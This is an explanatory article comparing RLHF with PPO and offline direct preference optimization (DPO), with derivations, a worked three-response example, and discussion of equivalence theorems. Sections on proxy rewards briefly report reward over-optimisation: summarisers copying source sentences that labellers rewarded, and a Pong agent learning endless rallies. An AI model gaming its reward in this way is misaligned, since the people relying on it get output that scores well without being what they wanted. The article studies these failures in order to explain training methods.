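# RLHF with PPO or offline preference training: when a fixed dataset makes the full pipeline unnecessary, and how reward errors damage it

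## How does RLHF with PPO turn preference labels into a trained model?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments about which of two answers is better. Developers first fit a separate network, the reward model, to these judgments so that it gives any answer a numerical score. They then train the language model by reinforcement learning. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. The classic algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how much each update changes the language model.

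RLHF with PPO suits tasks where quality is easy to recognise but hard to define. Nobody has a formula for a good summary, but most readers can pick the better of two. The drawback is that the method needs several large networks and a complicated training loop. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a simpler alternative that trains the language model directly on the preference labels and, according to *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), needs no sampling from the model during training. This makes the full pipeline harder to justify, especially when the set of labels is fixed.

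### Origins

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled the basic scheme up to deep neural networks, using simulated robots and Atari games rather than text. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and picked the better clip in each pair. A network learned to predict their choices, and its predictions served as the reward. With 700 comparisons, the simulated robots nearly matched robots trained on the tasks' real reward functions. With 900 comparisons, less than an hour's work, a robot learned to do backflips, for which no reward function existed. The paper used older reinforcement learning algorithms than PPO, which appeared a month later.

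Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied the scheme to language models in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), using PPO to train a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues refined it on summaries of Reddit posts in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). The best-known version is InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues trained on general instructions in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Their labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

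### From demonstrations to preference pairs

A pretrained language model continues text and does not reliably answer questions, so the pipeline begins with supervised fine-tuning. For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors wrote example answers, and Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers on roughly 13,000 prompts.

One copy of the fine-tuned model then undergoes further training. This copy is called the policy in reinforcement learning, and for a language model it is a probability distribution over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$, written $\pi(y \mid x)$. A second copy, the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, stays frozen and is used to measure how far the first copy has moved.

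Labellers then see several responses to one prompt and say which they prefer. A preference pair is two responses to the same prompt and a label for the preferred one. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank between four and nine responses at a time, because one ranking of four yields six pairs and one of nine yields 36. They collected rankings for 33,000 prompts. If nobody adds labels after training begins, the collection is a static preference dataset.

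To illustrate the rest of the pipeline, suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference policy gives them probabilities 0.50, 0.48 and 0.02. Their true rewards, meaning how good they really are to the people whose preferences matter, are 1, 0 and −1. The reference policy's average reward is therefore 0.50 × 1 + 0.48 × 0 + 0.02 × (−1) = 0.48.

### From pairs to a score

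People give choices, and reinforcement learning needs numbers. The bridge between them is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical assumption from 1952. It holds that each response has a reward $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

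Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the odds of a win. In the toy case, A's reward is one point higher than B's and two points higher than C's, so a labeller prefers A to B about 73% of the time and A to C about 88% of the time.

The assumption is convenient but not quite true. It rules out circular preferences and gives each response a single reward even where labellers have different tastes. It also implies that people almost never err when the difference in reward is large. Christiano and colleagues thought this unrealistic, so they assumed a 10% chance that the labeller answers at random.

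The reward model is usually the fine-tuned language model with its last layer replaced. In place of probabilities for the next token (a token is a word or a piece of one), the new layer puts out a single number. Training adjusts the network until its scores, fed through the Bradley–Terry formula, predict the labels. With $y_w$ for the preferred response and $y_l$ for the other one, the loss to minimise is

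$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

This is logistic regression on score differences. It recovers the size of a gap as well as its direction because labellers disagree. Suppose many people compare A with B and 73% choose A. A reward model that scores the two equally has an average loss of 0.693. A gap of 1 in A's favour lowers the loss to 0.582, the minimum possible. A gap of 2 reduces the loss on the majority's labels but increases it so much on the other 27% that the average rises to 0.665.

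The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change it. Rewards of 101, 100 and 99 would fit the labels as well as 1, 0 and −1. Developers choose the zero point by convention. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the contractors' own demonstrations had an average score of zero.

In a test at InstructGPT's scale, reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labellers whose data they had trained on, and 69.6% of those made by other labellers. The training labellers agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time, so much of the remaining error lies in the labels, and no reward model could remove it.

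### Proxy, gold and misspecified rewards

A reward model is only an estimate. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) call the learned score the proxy reward and the score treated as the truth the gold reward. In the toy case, the gold rewards are 1, 0 and −1. With human labellers, the gold reward cannot be observed directly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, define it as an unobserved function that encodes human preferences; developers have only a proxy fitted to some number of comparisons. To compare the two rewards, Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human labellers, fitted smaller proxies to its labels, and checked every result against its scores. Raising the proxy reward far enough can lower the gold reward, an effect called over-optimisation.

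Some of the gap between the proxy and gold rewards is noise from having few labels, and more labels shrink it. Reward misspecification, by contrast, is a systematic difference between the reward used in training and the preferences it should represent, so more labels of the same kind don't reduce it.

In the summarisation runs of Ziegler and colleagues, the trained models copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Labellers still preferred these summaries to the human-written ones, by 96% to 4% on Reddit posts. The researchers guessed that labellers checked for copying, which is quick, as a shortcut for checking accuracy. If that is right, the reward model fitted its labels well enough, but the labels differed from what the researchers wanted.

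### What the policy maximises

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N sampling, which requires no further training. The developer draws N responses from the policy and keeps the one with the highest score. With N = 2 and the true rewards, the toy policy would return A 75% of the time and average a reward of about 0.75. But every answer requires N generations. Reinforcement learning avoids this by building the improvement into the policy's parameters.

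It would be natural to maximise the expected reward and nothing else. In practice developers subtract a charge for moving away from the reference policy:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

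The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as the trained policy favours responses that were improbable under the reference. The coefficient β sets how heavily this divergence is penalised, so a smaller β lets the policy move further from the reference to increase its reward.

Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the KL penalty. It keeps the policy's answers varied, so that training does not collapse to a single stock response, and it keeps them close to the kind of text the reward model saw in training. Ziegler and colleagues add a third for their style tasks. Their labellers judged only whether a continuation had the target style, such as cheerfulness, and the KL penalty kept the text coherent and on topic.

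In the toy case with β = 1, a policy that always answers A earns a reward of 1. It also incurs a charge of log 2, about 0.69, because it has doubled A's probability, and so it nets 0.31. The untouched reference policy pays no charge and nets 0.48, so going all the way to A is worse than doing nothing. The best policy lies between them, and it has a known form, which Ziegler and colleagues state:

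$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

To find it, multiply each reference probability by the exponential of its reward over β, then rescale so that the results sum to one.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| True reward | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Reference probability × e^reward | 1.359 | 0.480 | 0.007 |
| Best policy at β = 1 | 0.736 | 0.260 | 0.004 |

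This policy has an average reward of about 0.73, and subtracting the KL penalty of about 0.12 leaves 0.61. Halving β to 0.5 would raise A's probability to about 0.88.

The optimum is easy to calculate for three responses, but a real model has more possible responses than anyone could list. Developers therefore can't do the rescaling step and have to approach the optimum by trial and adjustment, which doesn't always reach it. When Ziegler and colleagues compared their PPO policies with an estimate of the optimum on a task with a known reward, a significant gap remained after two million sampled continuations, though longer training closed most of it.

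### One iteration of PPO

PPO works in rounds. At the start of each round, the current policy generates a batch of responses to prompts. Ziegler and colleagues used batches of 512 responses for summaries and 1,024 for style tasks. The prompts don't need labels; Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 without any. The reward model then gives each finished response a single score.

The KL charge comes in token by token. A language model builds a response one token at a time, so the log-probability of the whole is the sum of the log-probabilities of its parts, and the charge splits up the same way. With $s_t$ for the prompt plus the tokens written before step $t$, and $y_t$ for the token written at that step, the reward at each step is

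$$R_t = -\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} \;+\; \begin{cases} r(x,y) & \text{at the last token} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

One score at the end of a long answer is a blunt signal. A response may score well in spite of a bad second sentence, and the score gives no hint of that. PPO therefore trains a further network, the value network $V$, which estimates from an unfinished response how much reward is still to come. If the estimate rises after a token, that token probably helped. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, make this precise with the one-step surprise $\delta_t$ and an advantage $\hat{A}_t$ that adds up the surprises from step $t$ onward (a separate discount on later rewards drops out here, because Stiennon and colleagues set it to 1 for language models):

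$$\delta_t = R_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad \hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2 \delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

When λ = 1, the advantage is the reward that followed minus the reward the value network predicted. A smaller λ gives more weight to the value network's estimates, which makes the advantage less noisy but also more affected by errors in those estimates.

If A, B and C are one-token answers and the value network has correctly learned that this prompt yields an average reward of 0.48, the advantages in the first round are 0.52 for A, −0.48 for B and −1.48 for C. There is no KL penalty yet because the policy still equals the reference. The update should make A more likely and B and C less likely.

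By how much is the question PPO was built to answer. Sampling is slow, so developers want several training passes over each batch (Ziegler and colleagues made four). After the first pass, though, the policy is no longer the one that wrote the batch, and Schulman and colleagues found that repeated passes without any restraint often led to destructively large changes. Their remedy starts from the ratio between a token's probability under the policy now in training and its probability under the policy that sampled it, $\rho_t(\theta) = \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)/\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)$, where θ stands for the policy's parameters. The clipped objective, which training maximises, is

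$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t(\theta)\,\hat{A}_t,\;\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t(\theta),\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\Big]$$

with ε = 0.2 as a typical setting. The clip function cuts the ratio off at 0.8 and 1.2. For response A, whose advantage is positive, the objective rises until A's probability has gone from 0.50 to 0.60, and then it goes flat. Past that point the samples of A exert no further pull in this round. For C the objective goes flat once the probability has dropped from 0.02 to 0.016.

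The minimum in the formula lets training correct moves in the wrong direction. If A's probability had fallen to 0.35, a ratio of 0.7, the unclipped term would be the smaller one, so the objective would not be flat and training would push A's probability back up. Clipping therefore removes the effect of a change in the ratio only where that change would improve the objective. Even with clipping, updates driven by other samples can still move a probability past the clipping limit.

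Schulman and colleagues compared ways of limiting policy updates on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best run gets 1. Clipping at ε = 0.2 scored 0.82, the best variant with a KL penalty instead of clipping scored 0.74, and using neither scored −0.39. The policies were networks with only two layers of 64 units, so the ranking may not carry over to language models. Clipping was equally appealing for its convenience. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that it approximates a trust region (a bound on how far the policy may move per update) without the second-order computations required by TRPO, an older method.

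After the last pass over a batch, PPO discards it, and the updated policy generates a new one. In the toy example, repeating this would raise A's probability from 0.50 towards 0.736. A's KL penalty rises with its probability, and at the optimum the reward minus the penalty is 0.613 for all three responses. No response is then better than average, so the advantages are zero and the policy stops changing.

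The clip and the KL penalty both restrict the policy, but the clip limits how fast it moves away from a recent version of itself, while the KL penalty limits its total distance from the frozen reference. With the clip alone, small changes can still add up to a large one over a long training run. Gao and colleagues ran most of their experiments with the KL penalty set to zero, relying only on PPO's built-in limit, and the policy's divergence from its starting point kept growing as training went on.

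All this takes four networks.

| Network | Starting point | During PPO | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Supervised fine-tuned model | Trains | Writes responses |
| Reference policy | Same model | Frozen | Baseline for the KL charge |
| Reward model | Same model with a scalar output, fitted to the preference pairs | Frozen | Scores finished responses |
| Value network | Usually the reward model | Trains | Predicts the reward still to come |

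Stiennon and colleagues made the policy, the reward model and the value network the same size. They gave the value network its own parameters because, when it shared the policy's, early updates partly destroyed what the policy had learned in pretraining. InstructGPT's final recipe adds a term that rewards the policy for predicting pretraining text well. Ouyang and colleagues added this term after PPO made the model worse at several standard language tests.

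### Fixed labels, new text

Human judgment enters once, through the reward model. PPO needs no further labels, so the policy can then generate as much text as the available compute allows. For their style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues trained a reward model on 5,000 comparisons of four continuations each, so labellers saw at most 20,000 continuations. PPO then sampled two million, so the reward model had to score about a hundred continuations for every one a labeller had seen.

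"Offline" and "online" have more than one meaning here. Ziegler and colleagues call data collection offline when people finish labelling before PPO begins, and online when they keep labelling the policy's latest output. Even their offline runs sampled new text in every round. For a comparison with DPO, it is more useful to call training offline if it uses only stored responses, and online if it also samples new ones from the current policy. PPO is online in this sense even when its preference dataset is fixed.

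No person labels the new text, and in the Atari experiments a similar lack of new labels mattered a great deal. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the labels at the beginning of training, the agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which produced endless identical rallies. They concluded that feedback should generally be collected throughout training. However, those early labels came from a stage when the agent could barely play. A language model starts out writing fluent text, and the KL penalty keeps it close to that starting point, so static labels will probably stay useful for longer.

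In Ziegler and colleagues' style tasks, labels collected in advance did as well as labels collected during training. People split 50–50 between the resulting models on sentiment and 48–52 on descriptive writing. But on summaries of Reddit posts, the model with continuing labels won 64% of comparisons according to the results table, or 71% according to the introduction. Neither figure deserves much weight, because in the same table a model trained on 60,000 labels beat one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time, which suggests that differences between single runs were largely luck. Continuous labelling was also a nuisance to run, and Stiennon and colleagues switched to collecting labels in large batches and retraining between them.

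A static dataset receives no further batches of labels. Suppose all the labels in the toy case compare A with B. The reward model can learn from them that A is about one point better, but they contain no information about C. Since C has a probability of 0.02, it will appear about ten times in the first 512 samples. Each time, the reward model extrapolates a score from whatever C has in common with A and B, and PPO raises or lowers C's probability accordingly.

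## Can the same labels train the model directly, and when is the result the same?

A static preference dataset already contains every human judgment that PPO will use, so DPO leaves out both the reward model and the sampling. It trains the policy on the stored pairs with the same kind of logistic regression that RLHF uses to fit a reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* proves that, in an idealised setting, the resulting policy also maximises the KL-regularised objective. Most of the dispute since then has been about how far real training departs from that setting.

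### From a policy back to its reward

With the rescaling step written out, the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The sum $Z(x)$ is called the partition function. In the toy case it is 1.359 + 0.480 + 0.007, or about 1.85.

To see why no other policy does better, solve the formula for $r$ and substitute the result into the objective. For any policy π, the objective at one prompt becomes

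$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The second term is zero if π equals π* and lowers the total otherwise, so π* is the unique optimum and its score is $\beta \log Z(x)$. In the toy case that is log 1.85, or 0.61, the same score as before. The reference policy has a KL divergence of 0.13 from π*, so it scores 0.13 less, or 0.48.

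Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real language model, so DPO uses the formula in the other direction. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The optimal policy and the reference policy therefore determine the reward, apart from a constant for each prompt. The first term on the right is the implicit reward, which is β times the log of the ratio of the response's probability under the optimal policy to its probability under the reference policy. In the toy case, A's probability rises from 0.50 to 0.736, so its implicit reward is log(0.736/0.50), or 0.387. B's is −0.613 and C's is −1.613. Each is the true reward minus 0.613.

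The unknown constant would be a problem if anything depended on it. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and both contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$. Subtracting one from the other removes it:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\right)$$

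For A and B the difference is 0.387 + 0.613 = 1, and σ(1) is again 73%. The formula contains no reward model and no sum over all responses.

*Direct Preference Optimization* shows that every reward function is equivalent to one of this form, provided that the reference policy gives every response nonzero probability. Adding a constant for each prompt to a reward function changes neither the preferences it predicts nor the policy that is best for it. Exactly one choice of these constants makes $Z(x)$ equal to 1 for every prompt, and the shifted function is then the implicit reward of some policy.

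### The loss and its gradient

The remaining step is to replace π*, which nobody knows, with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$. Its implicit reward is $\hat{r}_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, and training adjusts the policy until the gaps in implicit reward predict the labels:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat{r}_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat{r}_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

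This is the reward model's loss with the implicit reward in place of the network's score. Computing it requires only the log-probabilities that the policy and the reference model each assign to the two stored responses. Training therefore doesn't need two of PPO's four networks, the reward model and the value network.

The gradient of this loss is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\underbrace{\sigma\big(\hat{r}_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat{r}_\theta(x,y_w)\big)}_{\text{weight}}\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

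Training moves against the gradient, so each pair pushes the probability of the preferred response up and that of the other response down. The weight sets the strength of this push. It is close to 1 when the implicit reward is much higher for the other response, and close to 0 when it is much higher for the preferred one.

The weight makes training stop in the right place. At the start, the policy equals the reference, all implicit rewards are zero, and every pair has a weight of 0.5. Of 100 labels on A and B, 73 push A up relative to B and 27 push the other way, so A gains. As the gap in implicit reward grows, the weight on the 73 shrinks and the weight on the 27 grows. When the gap reaches 1, the weights are 0.27 and 0.73, so the two sides cancel out and the gap stops growing. With a constant weight, the majority's surplus of 46 labels would keep widening the gap indefinitely. *Direct Preference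 Optimization* reports that a naive version without the weighting can cause a language model to degenerate.

The DPO loss has no KL term. The KL penalty was used to derive the formula for the optimal policy, and only its coefficient β remains, converting changes in log-probability into reward. At β = 1, the policy has to change the odds between two responses by a factor of about 2.7 to express a reward gap of 1. At β = 0.1, the paper's default, the factor is about 22,000. A smaller β therefore lets the policy move further from the reference model, as in RLHF, but DPO never measures that divergence on text the policy generates.

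The derivation needs a reference policy, and the natural choice is the fine-tuned model that generated the responses. That model is often unavailable for public datasets. In that case, *Direct Preference Optimization* recommends first fine-tuning a substitute on the preferred responses, so that the reference policy roughly matches the text in the dataset.

### DPO on the toy case

Suppose labellers have compared every pair among A, B and C many times, and their choices follow the true rewards of 1, 0 and −1. The DPO loss for each pair is lowest when the gap in implicit reward implies the same split as the labellers' choices. At β = 1, a gap of 1 makes the model's odds of producing one response over the other 2.72 times the reference model's odds, and a gap of 2 makes them 7.39 times as high.

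| Pair | Labellers choosing the first | Gap that fits the labels | Odds under the reference | Odds after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 73% | 1 | 1.04 | 2.83 |
| B and C | 73% | 1 | 24 | 65.2 |
| A and C | 88% | 2 | 25 | 184.7 |

The only probabilities that have these odds and sum to one are 0.736, 0.260 and 0.004. RLHF with the true reward would reach this same policy at its optimum. There is no need to calculate $Z(x)$, because a language model's probabilities always sum to one, which determines the missing constant.

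### Variants, and DPO with fresh samples

Later methods change DPO's loss, its data requirements or its use of a reference policy. Identity preference optimization (IPO) replaces the logistic loss with a squared loss that aims for a fixed gap between the two log ratios. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) states that this keeps the policy from drifting too far from the reference. Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) uses a value function from behavioural economics and, according to *Relative Preference Optimization* (2024), does not need paired feedback. SimPO drops the reference policy and scores a response by its length-normalised log-probability. In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this choice a heuristic with no derivation from the RLHF objective.

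Online DPO applies the DPO loss to new response pairs generated during training. In each round, the current policy writes several responses to a prompt, and a reward model or another judge picks a better and a worse one. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, drew 25 responses per prompt, paired the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring, and used the policy that had generated them as the reference. Online DPO needs neither PPO nor a value network. When the judge is a reward model, it still has RLHF's two stages, so the objections to using a reward model apply to it too.

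### A reward model adds no human judgments

That case rests on the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. It holds that if one thing influences a third only through a second, then the third can't contain more information about the first than the second does. In RLHF, people's preferences shape the labels, the labels shape the reward model, and the reward model shapes the policy. Let $I$ stand for mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Then, for a given starting model,

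$$I(\text{preferences};\,\text{policy}) \;\le\; I(\text{preferences};\,\text{reward model}) \;\le\; I(\text{preferences};\,\text{labels})$$

Both routes begin with the same model. Pretraining has already taught it a good deal about what people like, which matters to the result but favours neither route.

Swamy and colleagues conclude that a reward model can lose information from the labels but can't add any, and neither can sampling from the policy. If the labels compare only answers A and B, the reward model's score for answer C remains a guess however often PPO samples C. PPO can also use additional prompts without labels, but from these the developer can learn only what users ask about, not which answers people prefer.

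The inequality limits how much information is available, but it doesn't guarantee that a given training method can extract it, so it can't settle by itself which method gives the better model. Still, PPO takes more compute, so anyone who argues for using it on a static dataset has to explain how training with a reward model, which is a lossy summary of the labels, could help.

### Two proofs of the same optimum

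Swamy and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, training a reward model and then optimizing the policy against it gives the same result as training the policy directly on the labels. Any policy can serve as a reward function that scores each response by its log-probability. Their key assumption is that the reward model can represent exactly the reward functions that policies define in this way.

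Their first theorem leaves out the reference policy. In place of the KL penalty, the policy earns a bonus for entropy, meaning for keeping its probabilities spread out. The proof then has three steps:

1. Fitting the reward model and fitting the policy directly are now the same problem, with the same loss and the same set of candidate functions. Both fits therefore find the same function, so the reward model's score for a response is its log-probability under the directly fitted policy.
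2. With an entropy bonus, the best policy for a reward $r$ is proportional to $e^r$. If $r$ is the log-probability under the fitted policy, then $e^r$ is that policy.
3. The network can represent this policy, since direct fitting produced it, so exact reinforcement learning returns it.

In the toy case, fitting the model directly to the labels without a reference model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, whose natural logarithms fall by 1 at each step. Reinforcement learning on rewards of 1, 0 and −1 with an entropy bonus gives the same probabilities.

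The second theorem adds the reference policy back, so it covers DPO itself. The optimum is now the product of the first theorem's policy and the reference policy, rescaled. Multiplying 0.665 by 0.50, 0.245 by 0.48 and 0.090 by 0.02, then dividing by the total, gives 0.736, 0.260 and 0.004 once more. A network might be able to represent two policies but not their product. The theorem therefore assumes realizability, meaning that the network can represent the policies that minimise the loss among all conceivable policies, both with the reference and without it.

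The theorems "RLHF is MLE" and "RLHF is DPO" depend on several conditions. Both routes must use the same labels and the Bradley–Terry loss. The reward model and the policy must be able to represent the same rewards. Every optimisation must be exact, including the reinforcement learning. The proofs also assume that each optimum is unique, although Swamy and colleagues note that the argument applies to sets of optima when it is not. They set β to 1 for simplicity. "RLHF is DPO" also requires realizability.

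Neither theorem requires a large dataset or one that covers the policy's likely responses. The labellers also don't have to follow the Bradley–Terry model, as long as both routes use its loss. Suppose 73% of people preferred A to B, 73% preferred B to C and 73% preferred C to A, with equal numbers of comparisons. No set of rewards can match these circular preferences. The best fit gives all three responses the same reward, so both routes would return the reference policy unchanged.

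These theorems give conditions under which the two methods produce the same result, but little information about how good that result is. When the conditions hold, PPO on a static dataset uses more compute to do what logistic regression would do. Practice may not meet the conditions closely. In experiments that Swamy and colleagues designed to stay close to the theory, online DPO still beat offline DPO.

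### When the reference policy favours the rejected response

Yang and colleagues argue that the equivalence has a hidden condition, which depends on the reference policy. Their argument is about the log odds that a policy gives the preferred response over the rejected one, $\delta_\pi = \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi(y_l \mid x)$. A positive value means that the policy is more likely to write the preferred response. From the formula for the best policy,

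$$\delta_{\pi^*} = \delta_{\text{ref}} + \frac{r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

The reward gap shifts the reference policy's log odds by a fixed amount, and that amount may be too small to change their sign.

Suppose C is an unusual answer whose reward is one point higher than B's. The reference policy writes B 24 times as often as C, so its log odds of C over B are −3.18. At β = 1 the difference in reward adds 1, so the best policy has log odds of −2.18 and still writes B about nine times as often as C, although 73% of labellers prefer C.

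DPO's loss does not reveal this, because it depends on how far the policy has moved relative to the reference, and the policy has moved by exactly the right amount. The loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.582, its minimum for a 73–27 split. Yang and colleagues call the region where a policy has improved on the reference but still favours the rejected response the "undesirable solution space". In their geometric interpretation, DPO with a large β behaves like a ranking loss that only requires the policy's log odds to exceed the reference's. If the reference's log odds are −3.18, the policy's need only exceed −3.18.

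They also argue that DPO can get stuck in this region because its gradient fades. If the pair has only one label, and it favours C, DPO keeps raising C's odds for as long as training continues. But by the time C is as likely as B, the pair's weight in the gradient has fallen from 0.5 to 0.04 and its loss from 0.693 to 0.041. A developer who stopped at a loss of 0.1 would have a policy that looks well trained but still prefers B. At β = 0.1, the pair's weight would still be 0.42 when C caught up, so the fading would be serious only for pairs where the reference favours the wrong response much more strongly.

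Yang and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF also produces a policy that prefers the rejected response in the same situation. They defend this as the optimal trade-off between reward and KL penalty, and as a problem that developers can diagnose and fix by lowering β or improving the reward model. DPO, they say, "silently optimizes a different objective". The two methods differ less than this suggests, because lowering β to 0.25 would make C about 2.3 times as probable as B at the optimum of either one. The wrong ranking doesn't show in DPO's loss curve, but developers can detect it from log-probabilities that the training code already computes.

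Yang and colleagues make a stronger claim in a theorem, which states that DPO and RLHF optimise equivalent objectives if and only if the reference policy avoids this situation on every pair. The "only if" half looks doubtful. Its proof starts from the RLHF optimum, makes the preferred response slightly more probable, and shows that the DPO loss falls. But the proof includes only labels that favour that response. When labels are unanimous, making the preferred response more probable always lowers the DPO loss, however good the reference policy is, so the same argument would also rule out equivalence in the cases where the theorem says it holds. If labels split as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, the minority labels prevent this shift, and DPO's optimum has log odds of −2.18, the same as RLHF's. An equation in the paper's appendix gives DPO this optimum without any condition on the reference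 policy.

The objectives therefore seem to diverge because of unanimous labels rather than a bad reference policy. An explicit reward model is vulnerable too, because it can always lower its loss on a unanimous pair by widening the gap between its scores further.

The narrower finding, that a low DPO loss does not mean the policy ranks the responses correctly, still holds. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) had already proved a version of it for IPO, whose loss can reach zero while the policy still favours the rejected response. Yang and colleagues found this situation in 45.5% of preference pairs for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1. The reference policy's log odds had a standard deviation of 46.69, while the reward gap divided by β averaged only 0.20.

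An average addition of 0.20 to the log odds at β = 0.1 implies a reward gap of 0.02, which would mean that people chose the better response only 50.5% of the time. More likely, the reward scores were on a smaller scale than the Bradley–Terry model assumes. But even a gap of a full point would add only 10 to the log odds, which is small compared with a spread of 47. The spread is so large because the log-probability of a response is a sum over all its tokens, so a long answer can be far less probable than a short one for reasons unrelated to quality. Assigning a higher probability to the rejected response is therefore a less serious fault than it sounds, because a policy can give good answers even when each exact wording is very unlikely.

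To test the effect of a bad reference, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the dataset, then trained it on the rest with either DPO or their own method, constrained preference optimization (CPO). CPO requires a larger margin on pairs where the reference gives the responses low probability. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges answers, DPO's length-adjusted win rates were 17.2%, 15.5% and 16.0%, and CPO's were 27.6%, 27.4% and 24.3%. This is good evidence that a margin helps when the reference policy is poor, but the test included no RLHF run, so it doesn't show whether RLHF would have done better than DPO.

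### Assumptions that may fail

The equivalence between the two routes depends on all of the following.

- **The reward model learns from the same labels as the policy.** Developers with a static dataset can still use a reward model that somebody else fitted to other comparisons. PPO then draws on judgments that DPO never sees, and the information argument no longer applies. Swamy and colleagues observe that the best reward models often train on a wider range of data than offline preference datasets contain.

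- **The reward model and the policy can represent the same rewards.** Developers usually build both from the same starting model, which makes this plausible. But a reward model gives one score after reading the whole response, while the implicit reward is a sum of terms for individual tokens.

- **The policy can represent the optimum.** If it can't, each route settles for an approximation, and the approximations differ. Reinforcement learning gives most weight to errors on responses that the trained policy writes often. DPO gives most weight to errors on pairs that are common in the dataset.

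- **Training reaches the optimum.** PPO approaches it by sampling and may stop short, as Ziegler and colleagues saw. DPO's gradient shrinks as the loss falls, so where it ends up depends partly on when the developer stops.

- **The labels single out one policy.** DPO's loss fixes the odds between two responses and leaves the probability of each one free. If every label compares A with B, then probabilities of 0.37, 0.13 and 0.50 fit as well as 0.736, 0.260 and 0.004, even though the first policy gives half its answers to the worst response. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) argues that real datasets almost always have too few constraints, and that the KL penalty then loses its force in DPO and IPO alike.

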